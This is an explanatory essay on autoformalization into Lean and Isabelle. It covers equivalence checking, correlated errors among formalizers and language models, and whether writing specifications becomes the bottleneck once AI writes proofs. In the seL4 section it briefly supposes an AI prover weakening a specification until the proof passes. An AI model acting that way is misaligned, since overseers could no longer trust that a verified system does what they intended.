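### Why comparing the text is not enough

Two Lean statements can look almost identical but mean different things, as the two kinds of subtraction show, or look different but mean the same thing. In *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give two equivalent versions of a theorem about finite groups with an even number of elements. In one, the condition is that dividing the group's size by 2 leaves remainder 0. The other uses Mathlib's word for "even".

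Experts labelled 200 pairs of statements for the same paper and judged 70 of them equivalent. BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation, accepted only 17 of those 70 even at its best setting, and it wrongly accepted 10 of the other 130.

Comparing the formulas' structure has a similar problem. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) introduces a measure that counts the changes needed to turn one formula's tree of operations into the other's. Dai and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of Claude Opus 4.7. The success rates from the two judges differed by 7 percentage points when the translator made a single attempt, but by 26 to 37 points when it could use Lean's feedback. Between 30% and 56% of GTED's wrong rejections came from rewrites the translator had to make for Lean.

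### What an equivalence proof shows

No program can decide for every pair of formal statements whether they are provably equivalent. Lean can in principle prove that a computer program eventually stops by following its run to the end, and a sound system cannot prove this about a program that never stops. The statement that a given program stops is therefore provably equivalent to "0 = 0" exactly when the program does stop, so an algorithm that could always decide equivalence would solve the halting problem.

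A prover therefore has to stop at some point, and its failure to prove two statements equivalent doesn't show that they differ, since there may be a proof it didn't find. To show that two complete statements have different truth values, someone must prove one and refute the other, which for an open problem is at least as hard as solving it. Comparing the definitions inside the statements is usually easier, as with the class 0 mod 1.

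A proof that two formalizations are equivalent can also be uninformative, because any two theorems imply each other. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that Lean can prove "5 is prime" equivalent to "√2 is irrational". Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* with "1 + 1 = 2" and Fermat's Last Theorem. In each case the prover proves the conclusion directly, without using the assumption.

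This can hide mistakes. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) describes a test in which Aristotle had to formalize the theorem that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can weigh any whole number in exactly one way. Aristotle formalized only the claim that there is a way, omitting that there is only one. Both versions are true, so a strong prover could prove them equivalent and the omission would go unnoticed. Two wrong versions can also agree. If one formalizer of problem 7 omits "greater than 1" and another omits "distinct", both statements are easy to prove and therefore provably equivalent.

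### Voting among ten translations

In 2024, language models were much more likely to translate a math problem correctly into formal language at least once in ten attempts than in a single attempt. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to pick out the correct translation automatically in *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*. They had GPT-4 and four other models translate each problem ten times into the language of Isabelle. They used automatic provers to group equivalent translations, and gave a translation a higher score if its group was larger. They also translated each one back into English and scored its similarity to the original problem.

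In one problem, the task is to multiply 0.666… by 6. GPT-4 translated it four times, writing the first number as 2/3 twice, as 0.66 once and as 0.6666 once. With 0.66 or 0.6666, the claim that the product is 4 is false. Any two false statements are logically equivalent, so comparing whole statements would have produced a two-to-two tie. Li, Wu and colleagues compared assumptions and conclusions separately, so the two wrong versions no longer matched each other and the correct pair was the largest group. But their test still treated the correct version as equivalent to "4 = 4", which is one reason they added back-translation.

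| How the method chose among GPT-4's ten translations | Correct on 400 MATH problems | Correct on miniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own ranking | 37.5% | 32.9% |
| Largest group | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| Closest back-translation | 39.5% | 34.9% |
| Both scores combined | 45.3% | 43.6% |

People checked the MATH results, while automated provers compared the miniF2F results with the benchmark's own formal statements. Voting helped, but it selects a common mistake over a rare correct translation, and it can't help if all ten translations are wrong.

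These results are now mainly of historical interest. The newest models scored 83% on textbook statements in a single attempt, although on different problems and with a different judge. Newer systems also let AI agents reconcile their translations instead of counting votes. igorrivin reports that such a system correctly translated 97.4% of 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook, compared with 85.2% for the best single model, GPT-5.4. This figure needs independent confirmation because it comes from the system's developer, who offers the system as an online service and does not explain in detail how the agents reach agreement.

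### Stricter tests of equivalence

Liu and colleagues restricted the prover so it could find only short, direct connections between two statements. Their test, BEq, adds one statement to Lean as an unproved theorem and asks a language model to derive the other from it. The model may use only eleven of Lean's proof commands, and its proof must mention the first statement. The test repeats this in the other direction. BEq accepted 51 of the 70 equivalent pairs and none of the pairs that differed. A vote among 16 verdicts from a language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, accepted 60 of the 70 equivalent pairs, but also 25 that differed.

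BEq missed more on other data, recognizing 47% of the correct translations on miniF2F and 16% on ProofNet, according to *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)*. In *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) replaced BEq's language model with a fixed list of proof strategies. Their version, BEq+, recognized 48.3% of the correct translations in a larger collection, compared with 30.9% for a simpler test.

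Restricting the prover does not reliably exclude proofs that ignore the assumption. Yu and colleagues made 50 pairs of unrelated statements that are easy to prove, such as "n · 1 = n" for numbers and "s = s" for text, and BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of them. Among 2,236 pairs that people had labelled different, BEq+ wrongly accepted 2 in its standard form and 16 with a stronger prover, GPT-5.6 Luna.

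The 2026 methods therefore restrict the proof or the comparison. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues let any prover search for a proof, but accept it only if it turns one statement into the other by permitted steps, such as rearranging the logic or rewriting with an equation from Mathlib. The proof must also use the first statement. Their own search program accepted 242 of 369 equivalent pairs and none of the 934 other pairs, while BEq+ accepted 228 of the equivalent pairs and 10 of the others.

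GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote proofs. With two of the four prompts, it proved both directions for more than 40 of 104 non-equivalent pairs. The audit rejected all of these and accepted up to 330 of 407 equivalent pairs. But the 104 pairs were originally labelled "equivalent", and most were reviewed because the study's own tools had not accepted them. People made the final decisions, but a pair that the tools wrongly accepted was less likely to be relabelled, so the audit's perfect score on these pairs is weaker evidence than it looks.

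Yu and colleagues' program matches assumptions with assumptions and conclusions with conclusions, then returns "equivalent", "not equivalent" or "inconclusive". It accepted none of the 50 unrelated pairs, but it is very strict. Of 787 pairs that reviewers considered faithful rewordings, it accepted at most 59% and declared about 32% not equivalent. For real numbers, it would treat "a < b" and "a + 1 < b + 1" as different. A "not equivalent" verdict proves that two statements fail the program's definition of equivalence, but they may still mean the same to a mathematician.

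All these tests were designed to compare a translation with a trusted reference. Someone asking a new question has no reference, so they have to compare the translations with each other. If the translations share a mistake, it will pass every test, as happened with some of CLEVER's faulty references.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers encountered the problem of shared mistakes decades ago. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several people each write a program for the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that the cost mostly limited interest to safety-critical systems, and that people are trying the idea again now that language models write programs cheaply.

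Some systems compared only two programs and treated disagreement as an alarm. Swedish State Railways, for example, turned signals red if its two programs differed. Sending disagreements between formalizers to human reviewers works the same way. Both methods depend on the assumption that people working separately rarely fail together.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to correct. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs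 and compared the results with those of a more thoroughly tested program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

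Their published counts also show how much a majority vote among three programs would have helped:

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | About 1 |
| Majority of three, as observed | About 37 |

Voting would have reduced failures about 19-fold, which is a large benefit but far smaller than independence predicts.

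About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 0° and forgot 180°. Knight and Leveson found nothing in the specification to explain these mistakes. The shared faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so working at different universities did not prevent them.

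### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students blamed the result on how the experiment was run. They argued that the student programmers had followed no proper development process and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

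In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argue that counting identical faults does not test independence, because programs can fail on the same input due to different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. Similarly, two Lean kernels with different bugs accepted the same Collatz "disproof". *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later examined the faults in detail. The reply also cites a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method close to the one the critics recommended and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* is the NASA experiment researchers' fuller account.

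Knight and Leveson have the better evidence on independence, because the critics had not tested it. But they claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it doesn't work. They also warned that their result might not extend to other applications.

One objection is more relevant to formal statements than it was to missiles. Mark Joseph, one of the critics, argued that a vote gives a wrong answer only if a majority make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That is true of an interceptor, which has to launch in time. But a person comparing formal statements of their question can usually wait, so two different mistakes do little harm if the disagreement leads someone to check the statements.

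### Hard questions and joint failure

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a model that explains why separate work does not produce independent failures. Applied to formal statements, let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen formalizer mistranslates a particular question. Two formalizers who work separately both mistranslate that question with probability θ². Averaged over all questions, the probability that both fail is

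E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over questions and Var(θ) is the variance in difficulty across questions. The two failures are independent overall only if every question is equally hard.

Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and each formalizer mistranslates an easy question with probability 2% and a hard one with probability 42%. The average error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42% = 10%, so if errors were independent, two formalizers would both fail on 1% of questions. The actual figure is 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42², or about 3.6%. If the first formalizer has failed, the question is probably a hard one, and the second then fails with probability 36% instead of 10%. Adding a third formalizer also helps less than it would under independence, since all three fail on about 1.5% of questions instead of 0.1%.

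### How often language models make the same mistake

The model assumes that two formalizers have nothing in common except the question. Language models also share training data, so they may fail together more often than the difficulty of the questions explains. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one set of questions, the rate was 60%, compared with the one third expected if models picked at random among three wrong answers. The correlation was higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models, which suggests that models are converging on the same errors as they improve.

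To see what this could mean for a cross-check, suppose the two formalizers in the example above make the same mistake in 60% of their joint failures:

| Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both statements faithful | 83.6% |
| One faithful, one wrong | 12.9% |
| Both wrong, with different mistakes | 1.4% |
| Both wrong, with the same mistake | 2.1% |

If the prover recognizes every equivalent pair and accepts no others, the formalizers agree on about 86% of questions, and about 2.5% of the agreed statements are wrong, compared with 10% for a single formalizer. People have to review the remaining 14% of questions. If the prover recognizes only 81% of equivalent pairs, the best rate in the SemantEq experiments, people have to review about 31%.

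The 60% is only a rough guide, because a mathematical sentence can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. Traps such as natural-number subtraction, though, tend to produce the same wrong statement each time. Nobody appears to have measured this rate for formal statements by current models.

### Which kinds of diversity help

Two formalizers of different kinds may find different questions hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to cover this case. If θ_A and θ_B are the two error probabilities for a question, the probability that both fail is

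E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same questions are hard for both formalizers, and negative if questions that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose each formalizer has a 42% error rate on 20% of questions and 2% on the rest, as before, but their hard questions don't overlap. Then they both fail on the same question only 0.36% of the time, which is less than if their errors were independent.

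**Different models.** Ten translations by one model, as in the 2024 experiment, are the easiest kind of variety to produce and probably the weakest. Given Kim and colleagues' results, models from different developers are a better choice, but the best models also make the most similar errors.

Pairing a person with a model is more promising, because the human authors and Claude tended to make different mistakes in the CLEVER audit. Experience alone doesn't guarantee different mistakes, though. The most experienced real-time programmer in Knight and Leveson's study made several of the same mistakes as others.

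**Formal languages.** A second language protects against quirks of the first, but Lean and Isabelle share some of them. In both, natural-number subtraction stops at zero and division by zero gives 0. Having different people write the specifications matters more. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which one person wrote specifications in three languages, and call their independence "syntactic only". In another project, two people wrote formal specifications separately, and the researchers checked mathematically that the specifications were consistent before anyone wrote the programs. This is close to the equivalence checks that people now run in Lean.

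**Source texts.** Formalizers who all work from one copy of a question will repeat its errors. For Erdős problem 918, one formalizer working from the 1968 paper and another working from the 1969 paper would have produced different statements. Using different source texts is the only one of the four approaches that can catch a mistake in the question's wording.

### When the question is ambiguous

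This variety doesn't guarantee a faithful statement if the question has more than one meaning. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) notes that a system may translate the same sentence differently on different runs, and that acceptable translations need not be equivalent. If all the formalizers happen to use the same meaning, the asker sees them agree and has no reason to suspect that there is another meaning. For instance, Lean's natural numbers include 0, so every formalizer may include it even if the asker counts from 1.

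If the formalizers interpret the question differently, a failed attempt to prove their versions equivalent can reveal the ambiguity. Yu and colleagues give the example "f is a constant function". One formalizer may write that any two values of f are equal, and another that there is some value which f always takes. The two differ only for the function from the empty set to itself, where the first statement is true because there are no values to compare, and the second is false because the empty set contains no value for f to take. Most askers could ignore this difference, but others matter more, such as the missing hypotheses people discovered when they tried to formalize Erdős problem 978.

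When formalizations disagree, showing the asker a case on which the versions differ is better than taking a vote, because the most popular meaning may not be the one the asker had in mind. For example, the asker can say whether the single class 0 mod 1 should count as a covering system without reading Lean.

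## The argument that writing specifications is the bottleneck

Many people who work on formal verification expect specifications to become the main obstacle once AI can write the proofs. Their argument has five steps:

1. Checking a proof is cheap.
2. AI is making proofs cheap to find.
3. Someone still has to say what the proof should prove.
4. No program can confirm that a formal statement matches a person's intention.
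5. The effort and the risk therefore move from the proof to the specification.

There is good evidence that proofs are taking less time and human effort to produce. In *Formal Proof with LLMs*, Kaliszyk (2026) describes how ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 turned 39 sections of topology into 78,277 lines of Isabelle in 19 active days, with only occasional human steering. For comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the original CompCert proof at 42,000 lines and about three person-years. The two subjects differ in difficulty, but that can't explain all of such a large difference in speed.

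The conclusion in step 5 needs the further assumption that specifications don't also become easier to write. AI systems also write specifications, and they have improved quickly. The work left for people could also be small, even if no program can do it.

### Four views of the bottleneck

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann holds a mild version of the argument. In *Prediction* (2025), he expects AI to make formal verification common in industry, and writes that the challenge will then "move to correctly defining the specification". He counts this as progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. He also suspects that the limiting factor will soon be engineers' habits rather than the technology. He thinks AI could help translate between formal and ordinary language, and calls the loss of subtleties in translation "a manageable risk", but gives no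 evidence that it is. The CLEVER audit found faults in half of the human-written specifications, which suggests that careful writing alone is not enough to manage the risk.

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research is more worried. In *Intent Formalization*, a March 2026 article, he argues that validating specifications is the central bottleneck because only the user can say which one is right. For example, a user who asks to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may want 1, 2, 3, 4, or may want both 2s gone, which leaves 1, 3, 4. Lahiri also calls the lack of formal specifications a bottleneck. The two problems need different remedies, because an AI that writes more specifications reduces the shortage but gives the user more to validate.

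Reading a formal specification is not a reliable way to validate it. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. The specification required the result to contain only elements found in both arrays, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, a mistake that an automated test exposed.

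Lahiri and his colleagues therefore built TiCoder, which asks users about examples instead of formulas. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a given output is right. For example, it might ask whether the shared elements of the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should be 2, 2. A user who says no wants each shared element listed once. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. The tasks were small benchmark problems, so the method may work less well for large systems.

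Researchers discussed the same difficulty in September 2025 at a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Chechik, Kang and colleagues report in *Specification Engineering* that little is known about what makes a specification correct. The participants could not agree on what a specification is, since some would include almost any software artifact, including code.

One speaker, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed, questioned the idea that writing a specification is a kind of translation, because the original requirements may not contain all the necessary information. He had given people and AI agents the same task of designing search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced well-formed documents but settled details too early and lost track of context. He called the results "specifictions". These findings are preliminary and come from one design task, but missing information is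 a stronger reason for caution than mistranslation, because even a perfect translation would lack any decisions that nobody had made yet.

Galois, a formal verification company, offers a fourth, competing view in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*. It agrees that AI makes proofs abundant, but argues that the last bottlenecks are in shared infrastructure. For example, researchers have written dozens of incompatible formal definitions of the C language, so theorems proved with one tool are often useless in another. Galois wants one shared definition for each major language, compilers with proofs, and common foundations for verification tools.

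Galois and Lahiri disagree less than it seems, because people also have to get a formal definition of C right. In a proof about a C program, that definition is part of the world model. But engineers can test it against real compilers, while only the user knows which duplicates to remove.

### What seL4 cost

The seL4 kernel is a good test of where the effort in formal verification goes, because its developers recorded their work in unusual detail. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of the computer. The team finished proving seL4 correct in July 2009, using the Isabelle proof assistant and no AI.

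The developers wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does. They also wrote a Haskell prototype, which a translator turned into a second, more detailed specification. One proof shows that the detailed specification follows the abstract one, and another shows that the C code follows the detailed one. The table combines line counts from 2009 with effort figures from Klein and colleagues' *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014).

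| Part of the project | Lines | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design and testing | 5,700 | 2.0 |
| C code | 8,700 | 0.2 |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | 0.3 |
| Detailed specification (setting up the translator) | 13,000 | 0.2 |
| The two proofs | 165,000 | 11 |
| General proof tools and libraries | – | 9 |
| Total | – | 22.7 |

Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the total at about 25 person-years. On either figure, the abstract specification took about 1% of the work and the proofs and proof tools took most of the rest, so proof was the bottleneck in 2009.

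Kleppmann uses seL4 to estimate that verification takes half a person-day per line of code. That estimate includes the nine person-years spent on general tools that other projects can reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that verifying a similar kernel with the same methods would take six person-years instead of twenty.

About 80% of the work on the first proof went into invariants, which are facts that stay true whatever the kernel does, such as that two objects in memory never overlap. Invariants are formal statements too, but nobody has to check that they match what someone intended. If a prover proposes a false one, the proof assistant will reject any attempt to prove it. AI can therefore take over much of this work safely. AI provers can already prove up to 78% of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4, although the benchmark gives them the statements.

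### What cheap proofs would change

Suppose that AI had supplied the 11 person-years of proofs and that the general tools had already existed. The project would have shrunk from 22.7 person-years to 2.7. How much of the remainder is specification depends on what one counts:

| What counts as specification | Person-years | Share of the remaining 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract specification | 0.3 | 11% |
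| Both specifications | 0.5 | 19% |
| Both specifications and the Haskell prototype | 2.5 | 93% |

The prototype arguably counts as specification work, since the translator produced the detailed specification from it. But users have to trust only the abstract specification, because the proofs connect it to the C code. When proofs take little effort, specification can become the largest share of the work without taking any longer. If AI had also written the prototype and the C code, people would have had only the abstract specification left to write, and it would still have taken about four months.

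Four months is probably too low an estimate, though, because the proof helped debug the specifications. The first proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed one. Around half of these related to bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the others made the proof easier. An AI prover might find such mismatches in hours, but someone would have to decide in each case whether the specification or the program was wrong. An AI that decided by itself could weaken the specification until the proof succeeded.

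A new requirement can also make an old specification inadequate. The seL4 team later proved that the kernel can keep one program's data secret from another. The abstract specification had left some of the kernel's choices open, and the team had to specify them before they could prove secrecy for the C code. Revising the specification and repairing the existing proofs took 18.5 person-months, more than four times as long as writing the original specification. Klein and colleagues don't say how much of this effort went into repairing proofs, which an AI could now largely do.

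The secrecy theorem still establishes very little about timing leaks, in which one program gets information from how long another takes. The formal models do not represent time, so making proofs about the same models easier would not close this gap.

### Objections and replies

*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on an Imperial College London website, objects that a complete specification of a messy application is often longer and harder to write than the application. The seL4 kernel is an exception. Its abstract specification is shorter than its C code, and only a third as long when both are in the same notation. But a kernel has an unusually well-defined job. In an online shop, the rules about discounts, refunds and taxes make up much of the program, so a complete specification might be no shorter.

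If a specification had to be as long as the program it describes, writing it would indeed take a lot of work, but verification would also be less useful, because people hope to review a short specification instead of a long program. A proof would still rule out mistakes in the code that don't appear in the specification, but it wouldn't save the reader any time.

Another objection is that people can write a specification once and use it many times. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a translation of 1,276 statements from Rocq, another proof assistant, into Lean. People wrote one program that generates the specification for each translation. By the company's own estimate, the human work took about two person-days, compared with 2.75 person-years by hand. Translation is an especially favourable case, because the original statement determines what the new one should mean, whereas someone who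 asks for a new program has no original to compare it with.

Shared specifications of common components, such as kernels and databases, could benefit many more projects. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, estimates that a core set of eight to ten would take 100 to 120 person-years, or 10 to 15 each, compared with four months for seL4's abstract specification. The difference is partly because a shared specification has to satisfy many organizations with different interests, and the article calls its development "largely a social process". AI can draft one quickly, but the organizations still have to agree on it.

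People can also settle for partial specifications. seL4's proof implies that the kernel never crashes as long as the proof's assumptions hold. A property like this excludes a whole class of faults, and people can specify it without asking users what they want. *The Specification Spectrum* recommends similar properties that a programming language can enforce through its types, for instance that a program only multiplies matrices of compatible sizes.

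Partial specifications often give the most benefit for the effort, but their coverage is easy to overestimate. The essay's example of a general property test for sorting checks only that the output is in order, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

Finally, proofs about large systems may continue to require a lot of work because the systems keep changing. When the seL4 team added a new kind of single-use permission, the change affected less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to verify. AI should reduce this work considerably. Tweag (2026), a software company, described a small trial in which a programmer wrote the specifications and a language model wrote the code and proofs. The programmer was impressed by how well the model handled changes that affect several parts of a proof at once, but was not convinced that this is an efficient way to write programs.

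### Labour, failures and automation

People who call specifications the bottleneck may mean that specifications take the most labour, cause the most failures, or are the part that automation cannot finish. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support the others.

The claim about labour was false for seL4. It may become true as proofs take less work, especially if validation is counted. At Dagstuhl, Pamela Zave reported that 62% of the code in her formal model of computer networks is there only to validate the model. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a guide to using AI agents with the proof language F*, warns that agents can produce far more than people can review. But if AI also helps with validation, total labour could fall even as specification's share rises.

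Whether the claim about failures holds depends on what counts as a specification. The article in Communications of the ACM asserts that errors are at least as common in specifications as in programs, but it gives no figures. In the three verified distributed systems, most of the bugs were in the unverified code around the programs, not in the specifications. The claim is more plausible if "specification" includes every assumption about the environment, but then it is close to a tautology, because a verified system can fail in few other ways. The main exceptions are bugs in the checker, such as the one behind the Collatz "disproof".

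The claim about automation is the strongest of the three. AI can draft specifications, test them and find cases where two drafts differ, but it cannot tell which duplicates a user wants removed if the user has given no indication. The remaining work may still be easy, since with a tool like TiCoder the user may only have to answer yes or no.

Lahiri's view that only the user can judge a specification is also too narrow for physical artifacts. No household buying a refrigerator in 1930 could have said whether the coolant would damage the ozone layer. AI may eventually be better than people at investigating such harms, but it still has to ask people what they want.
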